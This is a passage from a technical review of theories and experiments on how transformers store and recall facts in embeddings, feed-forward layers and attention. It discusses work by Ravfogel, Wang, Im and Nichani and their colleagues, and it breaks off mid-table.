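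The feed-forward layer contains nothing about Anna or Ben, so it would work equally well for any other subject. Changing a fact only requires changing one block of one embedding. The layer's width grows like $R \log N$, so squaring the number of subjects doubles the width. Storage still grows with the number of subjects, because each one adds a row to the embedding table.

A second version of the proof uses attention to do the selecting, with one head per relation and no feed-forward layer. If the prompt contains a head's relation, the head attends to the subject and copies the matching block. Otherwise it attends to the relation token and copies only zeros. A single head with a fixed query could not handle the swapped objects, but here the query comes from the relation token, so it changes with the question.

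The problem is even easier if every fact has its own object. Ravfogel and colleagues build the object's vector from the subject's code followed by the relation's code. Adding the vectors of the prompt's two tokens then gives exactly the right vector, using about $6 \log_2 (NR)$ dimensions and no selector.

### Training with learned and frozen embeddings

To test whether gradient descent finds such solutions, Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on up to 65,536 random facts (4,096 subjects with 2 to 16 relations each). They varied $d$ from 32 to 768, with a feed-forward width of $4d$ and three random seeds per setting. In the control runs, they froze the subjects' input embeddings at random values and trained all other weights, including the output vectors.

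With learned embeddings, 128 dimensions were enough for perfect recall at every number of relations. With frozen embeddings, the models needed 512 dimensions for 16 relations. The gap widens as the number of subjects grows. A further experiment with eight relations measured the smallest $d$ that gave 95% accuracy as $N$ increased from 128 to 32,768. With learned embeddings, each doubling of $N$ added a roughly constant number of dimensions. With frozen embeddings, the required $d$ grew roughly in proportion to $N$ when the feed-forward width was fixed at 64, and in proportion to $\sqrt{N}$ when the width was $4d$. An associative memory should behave this way, because the number of feed-forward parameters is proportional to $d$ when the width is fixed and to $d^2$ when it is $4d$.

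These results show that learned embeddings help. To find out how the models use them, Ravfogel and colleagues examined the trained embeddings. For each relation, they fitted a linear map from a subject's embedding to the vector of its object, then tested the map on held-out subjects. In models with enough dimensions, the maps found the right object almost every time. Since the facts are random, a map can't guess a new subject's object from the subjects it was fitted on, so the information must be in the embedding. Accuracy was at chance with frozen embeddings, which can't store the facts because training doesn't change them.

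A model might ignore information that a linear map can find. To test for this, they used the maps to swap one object inside an embedding. For Anna, they would compute the smallest change to her embedding that turns her place of work from London into Rome, then check whether the model now answers Rome and whether it still gives her original birthplace. Their score was the geometric mean of the two success rates. It was high wherever the model had enough dimensions, although they reported only the best of several versions of each swap.

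In the most telling experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues froze a trained model, drew new random objects for every subject and relation, and used the fitted maps to calculate embeddings that contained the new objects. Without further training, the model used its old feed-forward layer to answer a substantial share of questions about the new facts correctly. If that layer had stored the original facts, accuracy would have been at chance. The transfer was incomplete, so the layer may not be a perfectly general selector, but the result is hard to reconcile with the layer being a lookup table.

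### Errors when space runs out

If a subject's embedding is too small for all its objects, their codes overlap and the selector can no longer separate them. The model should then tend to confuse Anna's workplace with her birthplace, and not with some unrelated city. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this with 16 relations and too few dimensions, and compared learned and frozen embeddings at similar levels of accuracy:

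| Embeddings | $d$ | Accuracy | Errors that give another object of the same subject | Errors that give the object of a similar subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 24 | 6% | 78% | 3.2% |
| Frozen | 128 | 7% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Learned | 48 | 59% | 84% | 2.7% |
| Frozen | 256 | 55% | 39% | 0.5% |
| Random errors | – | – | 0.4% | 0.2% |

In the learned model with 48 dimensions, the correct object received 36% of the probability on average, and the subject's other objects together received 34%. When the model was wrong, the correct object typically ranked third out of 4,096, so the model had apparently identified the subject's objects but selected the wrong one.

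The two kinds of memory differ in degree. Frozen models also confuse a subject's objects far more often than expected by chance, probably because two questions about the same subject share half of their input. A high rate of such errors in a language model would therefore be weak evidence at most about which kind of memory it uses. Real objects of different relations are also often of different types, so few models would answer a question about somebody's birthplace with "physicist".

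### Chained questions

"Who is the mother of Anna's wife?" requires two facts, such as (Anna, wife, Beth) and (Beth, mother, Carol). In general, a chained question applies $k$ relations one after another. Ravfogel and colleagues prove a lower bound on the storage that a model needs if it has to answer at once. Let $W$ be the number of bits in the attention and feed-forward parameters and $D$ the number of bits in one embedding. Then

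$$W \ge \max\{B_{\text{global}},\, B_{\text{local}}\} - RD,$$

$$B_{\text{global}} = (R-1)N\log_2\tfrac{N}{e} - ND, \qquad B_{\text{local}} = p\left[R^k(\log_2 N - 1) - D\right], \qquad p = \left\lfloor \tfrac{N}{2R^{2k}} \right\rfloor.$$

$B_{\text{global}}$ comes from counting the possible ways to assign the objects. There are $(N!)^R$ of them, and at most $N!$ share any one set of answers to all the $k$-step questions. The model must therefore be able to represent at least $(N!)^{R-1}$ different sets of answers, so the weights and embeddings together must hold enough bits to tell them apart.

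$B_{\text{local}}$ concerns individual subjects. The proof picks $p$ subjects whose chains never meet, so each has $R^k$ answers that are independent of the others'. Of the embeddings, only those of these $p$ subjects and of the relations can help answer questions about them. If a subject's embedding is too small to store $R^k$ answers, the other weights must store the rest. With $R = 16$ relations, a subject has 256 answers at $k = 2$ steps and 65,536 at $k = 4$.

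Two constructions, each with $k$ layers, show how a model could meet this requirement. One uses small embeddings, with around $\log N$ dimensions, and gives every layer a lookup table of width about $NR$. The first layer finds Beth, the next finds Carol, and so on. The other puts all $R^k$ final answers into Anna's embedding, and each layer reads one relation and discards the answers that no longer fit. Its embedding dimension and width both grow like $R^k \log N$. For embeddings of intermediate size, the lower bound is much weaker, and Ravfogel and colleagues leave open how much storage a model needs.

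Writing out the intermediate steps, known as chain of thought, means that Anna's embedding doesn't have to contain anything about her wife's relatives. Once the model has written "Beth", the next pass starts with Beth's own embedding, which already stores who her mother is. Each step then requires recalling only one fact, so a single layer with about $R\log N + k$ dimensions and a width of about $R \log N$ can answer chains of any length $k$.

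Ravfogel and colleagues tested this with 2,048 subjects, 256 dimensions and chains of one, two and four steps. With learned embeddings and written steps, one-layer models were almost perfect in every setting, even with 16 relations and four steps, when the correct intermediate answers were already in the text. When a model had to use its own intermediate answers, accuracy fell only slightly, from 0.998 to 0.991 in one four-step case. Without written steps, performance dropped sharply as the number of steps and relations grew. Models with frozen embeddings failed in nearly every setting, with or without written steps.

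The lower bound does not explain the failures without written steps, though. If each number takes 32 bits, a 256-dimensional embedding has 8,192 bits, and neither $B_{\text{global}}$ nor $B_{\text{local}}$ is positive for any of these models. The models may have failed because they had only one layer, while both constructions use $k$ layers, or because training did not find suitable embeddings.

The path experiments of Noroozizadeh and colleagues don't contradict the bound, even though their models followed chains of up to ten edges without writing out intermediate steps. Each path in their graph has only one first node, so an embedding only has to identify the path. With random relations, the number of possible answers multiplies at every step.

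Evidence from larger language models is mixed. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models including GPT-4o failed to combine two invented facts from fine-tuning without writing out the steps, but could combine an invented fact with a real one. Models also struggle to combine facts given in the prompt, so storage is not the only obstacle. In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2026) put three people's birth years into the prompt, along with three statements that somebody was born in the same year as one of them. After training on a trillion tokens, transformers with 8 billion parameters answered about 50% of the two-step questions correctly, compared with 33% for guessing. Most of this advantage disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text. Newer frontier models answer many two- and three-step questions about well-known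 facts without written steps. Deep models could in principle do this by looking up one fact after another in successive layers.

Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that their result may help explain why reasoning improves factual recall, which Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues had found in *Thinking to Recall* (2026). But most of the questions in that study needed only one fact, and the more complex ones did not benefit more. Some of the gain came from extra computation alone. Without reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash had an accuracy of 20.6% on one set of questions and 45.7% on another. When Gekhman and colleagues replaced the model's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy was 26.2% and 55.4%.

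Recalling related facts helped further. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model gave a wrong name without reasoning but the right one after listing the earlier kings. This is somewhat closer to the chain-of-thought construction, because each name the model writes gives it another embedding to draw on. However, the model may recall false facts, a risk that the theorem leaves out. On the second set of questions, the final answer was correct in 71.1% of cases when all the recalled facts were true and in 32.2% when at least one was false. Part of that gap arises because hard questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared answers to the same question.

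### From the synthetic task to language

The construction assumes that every subject is a single token. "Marie Curie" is several tokens, which also appear in other people's names, so no row of the embedding table can contain only Curie's objects. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a small one-layer model on sentences about 4,610 real people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages, with one token per word. The model recalled 99.4% of the objects in a sample of its training sentences. Linear maps from the subject's input embeddings ranked the right object first in 71% of cases on average. In a similar run with a single token for each name, the figure was over 97%.

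In deeper models, they suggest, the list of objects may form in a later layer, after the tokens of a name have been combined. But this raises the question of storage again, because something has to turn the name into the list. A matrix memory could do this, since the attention-only construction of Nichani and colleagues maps "Japan" to the sum of Tokyo and yen. The associative and geometric accounts might then describe two stages of the same process, in which a lookup produces the list and a selector reads it.

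The random bijections give each object only one subject, but the one-step construction does not depend on this, so any number of people could have Paris in their birthplace block. A more serious problem is that the required dimension grows in proportion to the number of relations. In the experiments, 64 dimensions were enough to recall 99% of the facts for 16 relations, or about three bits per dimension. At that rate, a subject with 1,000 relations and a million possible objects for each would need about 6,600 dimensions, while the construction in the proof would need about 120,000. Regularities in real facts should reduce these numbers, but nobody has worked out by how much.

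Uniform attention is harmless when the prompt contains only a subject and a relation. Ravfogel and colleagues report similar results with learned attention. In a longer sentence, equal weights would add every other word to the sum, so attention would first have to select the subject and relation, as it does in the associative constructions.

Finally, Theorem 4.1 shows that suitable weights exist, but the evidence that gradient descent finds them comes only from the experiments. The trained models can't be using quite the same solution as the proof, because with 128 dimensions and 16 relations they have eight dimensions per relation, whereas the proof uses 72. A theory of training would have to explain how gradient descent fits the objects into so few dimensions, and why it moves facts into the embeddings at all when an associative memory can form within a couple of steps.

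## Facts stored as token statistics and weighted by attention

The attention-only construction of Nichani and colleagues recalls a fact by adding up two lists of objects, those linked to the fact's subject and those linked to its relation. Wang and colleagues replace these lists with graded scores and try to show how training produces them. In their account, each token stores a score for how strongly it indicates each object, and attention determines how much each token's scores count.

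Their account is attractive mainly because it gives a possible explanation, in two short equations, for why a model learns to attend to names rather than to the phrases around them. If this is right, it would also explain why a model often has to be trained on several wordings of a fact before it can use the fact in a new one.

### A score table and an attention weight

In the model, a prompt consists of $L$ tokens followed by a query token such as "was", and the object comes next. Wang and colleagues assume that the query token never changes, that every object is a single token, and that attention is linear. If token $s$ occurs $n_s$ times in the prompt, object $o$ gets the score

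$$\text{score}(o) = \sum_s n_s\, z_s\, y_{o,s},$$

and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Here $y_{o,s}$ measures how strongly token $s$ supports object $o$, and $z_s$ is the attention that the query token gives to $s$.

The values $y_{o,s}$ form a table $Y$ with one column per token. In a transformer, this table would be a product of the embeddings and the value and output matrices of attention, while $z$ would come from the embeddings and the query and key matrices. Wang and colleagues treat $Y$ and $z$ as free parameters instead. This is a big simplification, because changing one embedding in a real model affects both $Y$ and $z$. The model has no separate feed-forward layer, but they suggest thinking of $Y$ as a simplified one.

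They also assume that $Y$ learns much faster than $z$ ($\eta_Y \gg \eta_Z$), so attention is practically constant while the table settles. *Scan and Snap* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2023) made the same assumption in an earlier analysis with two such tables. *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (Han and Ghoshdastidar, 2026) provides some independent support. In a one-layer model trained to recognise whether a string contains a particular symbol, the output weights singled out the symbol before attention did. But that task involves no facts, and the order may differ for other tasks.

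### The table as a naive Bayes predictor

To describe where training leads, Wang and colleagues define a reference table $U$ with the entries

$$u_{o,s} = \frac{1}{z_s}\left[\ln \Pr(s \mid o) + \frac{1}{L}\ln \Pr(o)\right].$$

$\Pr(s \mid o)$ is the frequency of token $s$ in prompts whose answer is $o$, and $\Pr(o)$ is the frequency of $o$ as an answer. Putting these entries into the score cancels the attention weights. The $L$ tokens of the prompt each contribute $\frac{1}{L}\ln \Pr(o)$, so

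$$\text{score}(o) = \ln \Pr(o) + \sum_s n_s \ln \Pr(s \mid o), \qquad \hat p(o \mid \text{prompt}) \propto \Pr(o)\prod_s \Pr(s \mid o)^{n_s}.$$

This is the naive Bayes classifier, which is also used in spam filters. It scores each object by multiplying how common the object is by how frequent each token is in prompts about it. Suppose Paris and Tokyo are equally common answers, "France" is 50 times as frequent in prompts about Paris as in prompts about Tokyo, and "capital" is equally frequent in both. The classifier then favours Paris by 50 to 1.

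Wang and colleagues describe this prediction as the Bayesian optimum, which it is if the tokens of a prompt are independent of one another given the object. The words of a template are not independent, because words such as "golden" and "retriever" tend to occur together. If each word of a 40-word template happens to be 10% more frequent with one university than with another, naive Bayes multiplies the 40 ratios as if they were independent evidence and reaches odds of 45 to 1. Training on cross-entropy would correct this overconfidence, so the best table for real sentences differs from $U$. With a fixed $z$, the best table is the solution of a logistic regression, which uses the same additive score but accounts for overlapping evidence.

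Any additive score also fails on the swapped objects of Anna and Ben, and it can fail on names in the same way. Suppose that Anna Smith and Ben Jones studied law, while Anna Jones and Ben Smith studied physics. No choice of columns for the four names gives the correct field for all four people. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't explain how a model combines several tokens into one concept.

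### How the table settles

For a prompt with the correct object $o^*$, one step of gradient descent changes the table by

$$y_{o,s}(t+1) - y_{o,s}(t) = \eta_Y\, n_s\, z_s\, g_o, \qquad g_o = \mathbf{1}[o = o^*] - \hat p(o \mid \text{prompt}).$$

This is the same correction as in a matrix memory trained on cross-entropy, applied to every token in the prompt. The columns of tokens that aren't in the prompt don't change.

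Theorem 1 of Wang and colleagues follows the error of a column, $e_s = y_s - u_s$. Close to $U$, one step has approximately the effect

$$e_s(t+1) \approx \left(I - \eta_Y n_s z_s H\right) e_s(t) + \eta_Y n_s z_s\, \xi(t),$$

$$H = \text{diag}(p^*) - p^* p^{*\top}, \qquad \xi(t) = x_{o^*} - p^*.$$

Here $p^*$ is the vector of probabilities that $U$ would give for this prompt, and $x_{o^*}$ has a one for the correct object and zeros elsewhere. Applying the step repeatedly gives the theorem as Wang and colleagues state it. The factor in brackets shrinks the old error a little each time the token appears. The other term arises because a training example has only one object, even when the ideal prediction spreads its probability over several. This term averages out to zero, so the column ends up fluctuating around $U$. Wang and colleagues compare this movement to a damped oscillator, although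 it is random rather than periodic. If $U$ predicts the correct object with certainty, $\xi$ is zero and the fluctuation disappears.

The theorem simplifies the training process. Expanding the softmax in full gives $H$ multiplied by the combined error of all tokens in the prompt, $\sum_{s'} n_{s'} z_{s'} e_{s'}$, rather than by the error of $s$ alone. Training therefore corrects the total score, which can be divided in many ways among tokens that always occur together.

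The theorem implies that frequent tokens settle sooner, because they get more updates. A template's words appear with thousands of people, whereas a surname appears with few. Wang and colleagues use this to explain the plateau, a stretch of training in which recall hardly improves. In their view, the template columns have settled by then but the name columns have barely started to grow. Consistent with this, they found that a Pythia model's sampled answers to the same template were more alike during the plateau than at the end of training.

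Their claim that the model learns informative tokens quickly is harder to accept. They argue that a token like "John" makes the prediction nearly certain, which gives $H$ small eigenvalues. But with smaller eigenvalues, each step removes less of the error. With two possible objects and $\eta_Y n_s z_s = 0.1$, halving the error takes about 14 appearances of the token if the ideal prediction is 50–50, and about 350 if it is 99–1. The model may answer correctly long before then, but its scores approach their final values slowly.

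### How attention follows from the table

Attention learns from the same prediction errors as the table. In gradient flow, a prompt changes the two by

$$\dot y_{o,s} = \eta_Y\, n_s\, z_s\, g_o, \qquad \dot z_s = \eta_Z\, n_s \sum_o g_o\, y_{o,s}.$$

Multiply the equation on the left by $y_{o,s}/\eta_Y$ and sum over the objects, then multiply the one on the right by $z_s/\eta_Z$. Both now have the same right-hand side, $n_s z_s \sum_o g_o y_{o,s}$, so their difference is zero:

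$$\frac{d}{dt}\left[\frac{z_s^2}{\eta_Z} - \sum_o \frac{y_{o,s}^2}{\eta_Y}\right] = 0.$$

This is Theorem 2. It ties a token's attention to the length of its column, $\|y_s\| = \sqrt{\sum_o y_{o,s}^2}$:

$$z_s(t)^2 = z_s(0)^2 + \frac{\eta_Z}{\eta_Y}\left(\|y_s(t)\|^2 - \|y_s(0)\|^2\right).$$

A token can gain attention only if its column grows. The model doesn't need labels showing which words are important, because the errors that fill in the table also raise the attention weights.

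Wang and colleagues' proof, in their appendix, has unsquared learning rates, as above, but their main text prints the theorem with squared rates, as $(z_s/\eta_Z)^2 - \sum_o (y_{o,s}/\eta_Y)^2$. The squared version stays constant only if the two rates are equal, which contradicts the assumption that $Y$ learns much faster. In *Get rich quick*, Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024) find that $\eta_w a^2 - \eta_a \|w\|^2$ is constant for a small linear network that multiplies a number $a$ by a vector $w$. Dividing this by $\eta_a \eta_w$ gives the same unsquared form.

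The correct version also shows a drawback of assuming that the table learns much faster than attention. If $\eta_Y$ is 100 times $\eta_Z$, a column that starts near zero must reach a length of 10 before the token's attention can rise from near zero to 1. The faster the table learns relative to attention, the longer the attention weights depend on their random starting values.

### Common tokens and rare tokens

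To turn the theorem into a prediction, Wang and colleagues set $y_s = u_s$ and ignore the starting values. Since $u_s$ itself contains $1/z_s$, solving for the attention weight gives

$$z_s = \left(\frac{\eta_Z}{\eta_Y}\right)^{1/4}\left(\sum_o \left[\ln \Pr(s \mid o) + \frac{1}{L}\ln \Pr(o)\right]^2\right)^{1/4}.$$

They define the diversity index of a token as a constant minus this expression, so a token with a high index gets little attention. Their formula has the square root of $\eta_Z/\eta_Y$ in front because of the squared rates. This mistake changes the scale of the index but not the ranking of tokens.

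Wang and colleagues' explanation of words like "the" has a more serious problem. They say that such a token has a high index because $\ln \Pr(s \mid o)$ is negative with a large absolute value, but in the formula large absolute values give a low index and a lot of attention. The index of "the" is high, as their account requires, but this is because "the" is frequent with every object, so its log probabilities are fairly close to zero and its column is short.

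The formula still fails for words that are both rare and uninformative, but a property of training can fix this. The errors $g_o$ always sum to zero over the objects, so training never changes the sum of a column, as Tian and colleagues noted for their own table. With positive attention weights, every entry of $U$ is negative, so a column that starts near zero can't reach the matching column of $U$. It can only approach a centred version of that column, with the column's average subtracted from each entry. The centred table makes the same predictions, because adding the same amount to every object's score doesn't affect the softmax.

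The difference is easy to see with four equally common cities and three tokens. The lengths below leave out the factor $1/z_s$ and the small term for $\Pr(o)$:

| Token | Frequency with Paris | Frequency with each other city | Length, as in $U$ | Length, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 50% | 50% | 1.4 | 0 |
| "meanwhile" | 0.01% | 0.01% | 18.4 | 0 |
| "Dupont" | 1% | 0.01% | 16.6 | 4.0 |

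With the lengths from $U$, "meanwhile" would get more attention than "Dupont", even though it contains no information about the city. With centred lengths, only "Dupont" stands out. The two update equations then imply the account's central claim that tokens gain little attention if they occur about equally often with all objects, and more if they occur especially often with a few.

Some columns don't converge to a finite length. If a surname never occurs with a university, $\Pr(s \mid o)$ is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. Tian and colleagues point out the same problem in their model, where some entries of the ideal table are infinite and training can't reach them in a finite number of steps. For facts with a single correct object, $U$ is therefore better thought of as a direction in which the table keeps growing, more and more slowly.

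### Softmax attention and other optimisers

In linear attention, raising one token's weight doesn't lower another's, so "the" stays near its starting weight while others rise. Tian and colleagues analysed softmax attention on very long sequences, without a conserved quantity. They distinguish between distinct tokens, which appear before only one next token, and common tokens, which appear before several. Under their assumptions, distinct tokens always gain attention, and if there is only one common token, it loses attention. Among the distinct tokens, the one that occurs most often with the query gains the most. Attention then nearly freezes. This happens sooner when the output table learns faster, which leaves attention spread over more tokens. They also saw attention become sparse and freeze in small models trained on Wikipedia text.

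A follow-up by largely the same group, *JoMA* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2023), anticipated Theorem 2. It relates attention to the first weight matrix of a feed-forward layer, whose entries play the role of the table. For linear attention the relation is the same one. If the attention weight is $e^{z_s}$ instead of $z_s$, and both learning rates are equal, it becomes

$$z_s = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_o y_{o,s}^2 + \text{constant}.$$

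The appendix of Wang and colleagues omits the factor of one half. The exponential makes attention much more selective. If the squared column lengths of two tokens differ by 4, one token gets $e^2$, or about 7, times as much attention as the other. The formula needs further assumptions and an extra term for ordinary softmax attention, but in Tian and colleagues' tests of *JoMA* the formula still predicted the attention scores of a small model fairly well.

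The optimiser may matter more than the softmax. Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025), in *Transformative or Conservative?*, prove that quantities like this one stay approximately constant under stochastic gradient descent, with an error that shrinks with the square of the step size. If weight decay, which pulls all parameters towards zero, shrinks $z$ and $Y$ at the same relative rate, the difference between the two terms of Theorem 2 also decays towards zero, so the starting values gradually stop mattering. But for a simplified version of Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient, Marcotte and colleagues found numerically that attention layers have no conserved quantity, except when each matrix is a single number.

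Wang and colleagues trained Pythia and Qwen with AdamW, a relative of Adam, so Theorem 2 doesn't strictly apply to them. Informative tokens might still gain attention under AdamW because their gradients point in a consistent direction, but proving this would need a separate argument. In a small simulation with Adam, Tian and colleagues found that attention focused on different groups of informative tokens depending on the learning rate.

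### Attention and diversity in one-layer models

Wang and colleagues first tested the prediction in two one-layer models, one with linear attention and one with softmax attention. They trained the models on the biography data and counted only the loss on the first token of each object, as in the theory. The correlation between a token's attention and its diversity index was below $-0.8$ in both models, for both the raw values and their ranks.

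This strong relationship is the most direct evidence for the account, but it is less clear that diversity is the cause. The printed index also depends on how rare a token is, as the example of "meanwhile" shows. In the biographies, most names are both rarer and more informative than most template words, so attention that simply favoured rare tokens could produce a similar correlation. A fairer test would include rare words that occur equally often with every object, and would compare the printed index with a centred one.

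### One biography or five

Wang and colleagues ran the larger experiment to test whether the account can explain generalisation to new wordings. They used 100,000 of their 120,000 invented people and reserved the rest for a study of forgetting. They trained Pythia-160M and Qwen2.5-0.5B on one biography per person, on five, or on a number that varied randomly from person to person. Each biography combined randomly chosen templates in a random order. They then tested the models by having them fill in the objects in three further biographies of each person.

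| Model | Biographies per person | First-token accuracy, training texts | First-token accuracy, new texts | Exact match, new texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 1 | 95.8% | 15.4% | 2.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 5 | 95.4% | 94.7% | 81.3% |
| Pythia-160M | varied | 95.5% | 94.4% | 78.1% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 96.2% | 13.8% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 5 | 95.8% | 95.1% | 83.4% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | varied | 96.0% | 95.3% | 83.2% |

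With one biography per person, the models learned the first token of nearly every object in the training texts but could rarely produce it when the wording changed. With five biographies per person, this gap almost disappeared. The result when the number of biographies varied between people suggests that the models don't need the same amount of text about everyone.

Wang and colleagues explain the change through the diversity index. When each person appears in more wordings, each template appears with more people and therefore with a more even mix of objects. The template's words become less informative and receive less attention, so the model has to rely on the name, which is the same in every wording. To check this, they averaged attention weights over the layers while the models processed an example person's biography. The models trained on several biographies per person gave more attention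 to the name and less to the template.

The direction of this effect agrees with the theory, but its size is hard to explain. There are 100 templates for each relation, so with one biography per person, each template appears with about 1,000 people. If there are 100 majors, each one occurs with the template about 10 times, give or take 3. With five biographies per person, it occurs about 50 times, give or take 7, so the relative unevenness falls from about 32% to 14%. Attention grows with the square root of the centred length, so attention to the template's words would fall by about a third. This is an upper estimate, because these words also distinguish majors from birthplaces and employers, and that part of their columns doesn't change.

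An additive model also shouldn't fail on new wordings. Suppose every name were a single token. After one biography, the name's column would already favour the person's five objects. A new template would add a general preference for majors, learned from other people's biographies, and the sum would favour the right major. A model can fail this way only if it can tie an object to a particular combination of name and wording. Pythia and Qwen can do this because they have many layers and nonlinear feed-forward layers, but the theory's additive score can't.

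The experiment's results could have other explanations. Five biographies provide five times as much distinct text about each person, as well as more wordings and sentence orders. Training lasted 3.2 million steps, so a model with one biography per person also trained on each text about five times as often, which favours verbatim memorisation. Training on five texts per person that repeat the same wordings in different orders would help separate these causes.

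The attention measurements are weaker evidence still. Averaging over layers mixes heads that may do different things, and in a deep model the vector at a template word may already contain information about the name. Models also tend to give a lot of attention to the first token of a text, whatever it is, and biographies begin with the name. This tendency, known as an attention sink, could raise the figures for names in all conditions, although it wouldn't obviously explain the difference between conditions. Showing that attention to names causes the better recall would require changing a trained model's attention and checking whether its answers change.

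Wang and colleagues' data favour the additive account in one respect. They leave out the city where each employer is based so that no two relations share a pool of objects, which means the problem of the swapped objects can't arise.

### Associations in the first steps of training

If token statistics are what a transformer learns, they should be visible in the weights of models trained on ordinary text. Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, worked out what those weights should look like early in training. They study transformers with several attention layers, position information and residual addition, but without feed-forward layers. All the weights start near zero and train together with a single learning rate $\eta$. After $s$ steps, the output, value and attention matrices are approximately

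$$W_{\text{out}} \approx s\eta\, \bar B, \qquad W_{\text{value}} \approx \binom{s}{2}\eta^2\, \bar\Phi^\top \bar B^\top, \qquad W_{\text{att}} \approx \left[3\binom{s}{4} + 2\binom{s}{3}\right]\eta^4\, \bar Q .$$

The matrix $\bar B$ records how often one token directly follows another, compared with an even spread over the vocabulary. $\bar\Phi$ records how often one token appears anywhere before another in the text. $\bar Q$ combines these with a measure of interchangeability, which is high for frequent tokens that tend to follow the same words. In TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, $\bar B$ links "red" to "truck", $\bar\Phi$ links "fish" to "pond", and the interchangeability measure links "happy" to "sad".

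The powers of $\eta$ reflect the order in which the matrices start to learn. If all the weights start at zero, only the output matrix has a gradient at the first step. The value matrix can start to change at the second step, and attention at the third. Here, attention learns slowly because the starting weights are small, whereas Wang and colleagues make it learn slowly by choosing separate learning rates.

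In both theories, early learning consists largely of counting which tokens occur together, and attention comes to favour tokens that help predict the next one. The counts take different forms in the two theories. The entries of $\bar B$ are proportional to token frequency, so common words have a large influence at first. The log probabilities in $U$ describe a table whose values have had time to settle.

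Im and colleagues tested their formulas on a three-layer attention-only model trained on TinyStories with a 3,000-word vocabulary. At a learning rate of 0.005, the theorem guarantees the approximation for only about five steps. The learned matrices still pointed in almost exactly the predicted directions (cosine similarities above 0.998) after 100 passes through the data, or about 3,200 steps. At a learning rate of 0.05, the similarities stayed above 0.7 while the loss fell from 8.00, the level of random guessing, to 5.35. That loss is still high, so the experiment shows agreement only for a fairly early stage of learning.

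They also examined Pythia-1.4B, a larger model than the one Wang and colleagues trained. It has feed-forward layers, so they could not read the associations directly from its weights. Instead, they ran single tokens through the model and compared the similarities between the resulting vectors with those the formulas predict from web text. Early in training, the two matched closely in all layers, and the attention weights matched in all but the first. The match then weakened, beginning with the earlier layers. These tests support the idea that transformers begin with token statistics, but none of them measured factual recall, so they do not support the claim that a trained model still recalls facts this way.

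In the TinyStories model, Im and colleagues also removed the predicted component from one matrix at a time. Removing it from the output matrix raised the loss from 5.35 to 8.29, slightly worse than random guessing, and removing it from a value matrix raised the loss to between 6.19 and 6.53. Removing it from an attention matrix never raised the loss above 5.37. At this stage, the model's predictions depended heavily on the associations in its output and value matrices and very little on what attention had learned.

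## Whether attention or storage is learned first

Wang and colleagues assume that a token's stored scores settle before its attention weight changes much. Experiments with deeper models suggest instead that a model learns facts about individual people only once its attention has begun to pick out their names. The order determines what slows learning. If the bottleneck is storage, a model needs more exposure to each fact, but if it is attention, the model may be able to learn a skill from some facts that makes all the others easier to store.

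### Relation-only guessing in a one-layer model

Nichani and colleagues analysed training on the noise-token task for a single linear attention head with orthogonal embeddings and no feed-forward layer. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (2026) removes the orthogonality restriction for a training run of three steps. With orthogonal embeddings, each token $s$ has its own attention weight $z_s$ and its own column of scores $y_{o,s}$. The model adds up $z_s y_{o,s}$ over the prompt, as in the account of Wang and colleagues, but here the scores and the attention weights learn at the same rate.

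For a subject or relation $s$, gradient flow on the average loss gives

$$\dot y_{o,s} = p(s)\, z_s\, \big[p^*(o \mid s) - \bar p(o \mid s)\big], \qquad \dot z_s = p(s) \sum_o y_{o,s}\, \big[p^*(o \mid s) - \bar p(o \mid s)\big].$$

Here $p(s)$ is the share of prompts that contain $s$, $p^*(o \mid s)$ is how often $o$ is the correct object in those prompts, and $\bar p(o \mid s)$ is the model's average prediction for them. Each weight's equation contains the other weight as a factor, so a token can't learn scores without attention or gain attention without scores.

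The analysis starts from small "balanced" weights, with $y_{o,s} = \alpha$ and $z_s = \alpha\sqrt{|\mathcal{A}|+1}$, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the total number of objects. Nichani and colleagues had already found the conserved quantity that Wang and colleagues later extended to unequal learning rates. With the balanced start, it implies that at every moment

$$z_s^2 = \alpha^2 + \sum_o y_{o,s}^2 .$$

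For any single token in this model, then, attention and storage grow together, and the attention weight never falls below $\alpha$.

In Theorem 5, the loss converges to zero. The loss can't keep falling at a steady pace forever, so the gradient must eventually become arbitrarily small. One wrong answer for the capital of Japan is "yen". It is never correct when the prompt contains "capital", so $p^*$ is zero and the gradient for this entry has size $p(s)\, z_s\, \bar p$. Since $z_s$ is at least $\alpha$, a tiny gradient means that the model gives "yen" a tiny probability. The same argument applies to "Paris" as the capital of Japan, using the column for "Japan".

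This argument works only because no two relations share an object. The theorem would be false for the swapped objects of Anna and Ben, which this model can't store. The proof also gives no useful estimate of how long convergence takes.

Theorem 6 concerns the order in which tokens are learned. It assumes that all facts are equally frequent, that subjects far outnumber relations ($S \ge 8R\sqrt{2D}$, with $S$ subjects, $R$ relations and up to $D$ objects per relation), and that there are many different noise tokens. If $\alpha$ is small enough, the weights of all subjects and noise tokens stay below $\sqrt{\alpha}$ until the model's predictions are almost equal to $p^*(o \mid r)$, the frequencies of the objects for the relation $r$. At that point, a model asked for the capital of France spreads its probability over all the capitals it has seen. Nichani and colleagues regard this relation-only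 guessing as a form of hallucination, because the answer is plausible but usually wrong.

The relation comes first mainly because it occurs more often. Early in training, the model gives all objects about the same probability, and the two equations make both weights of a token grow exponentially at the rate

$$\lambda_s = p(s)\sqrt{\sum_o \left(p^*(o \mid s) - \tfrac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\right)^2} = p(s)\sqrt{\frac{1}{k} - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}},$$

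where the second form applies if $s$ occurs equally often with each of $k$ objects. Nichani and colleagues ran the model with 16 subjects, 4 relations and 8 objects per relation, or 32 objects in total. The formula then gives these rates:

| Token | Share of prompts | Possible objects | Growth rate |
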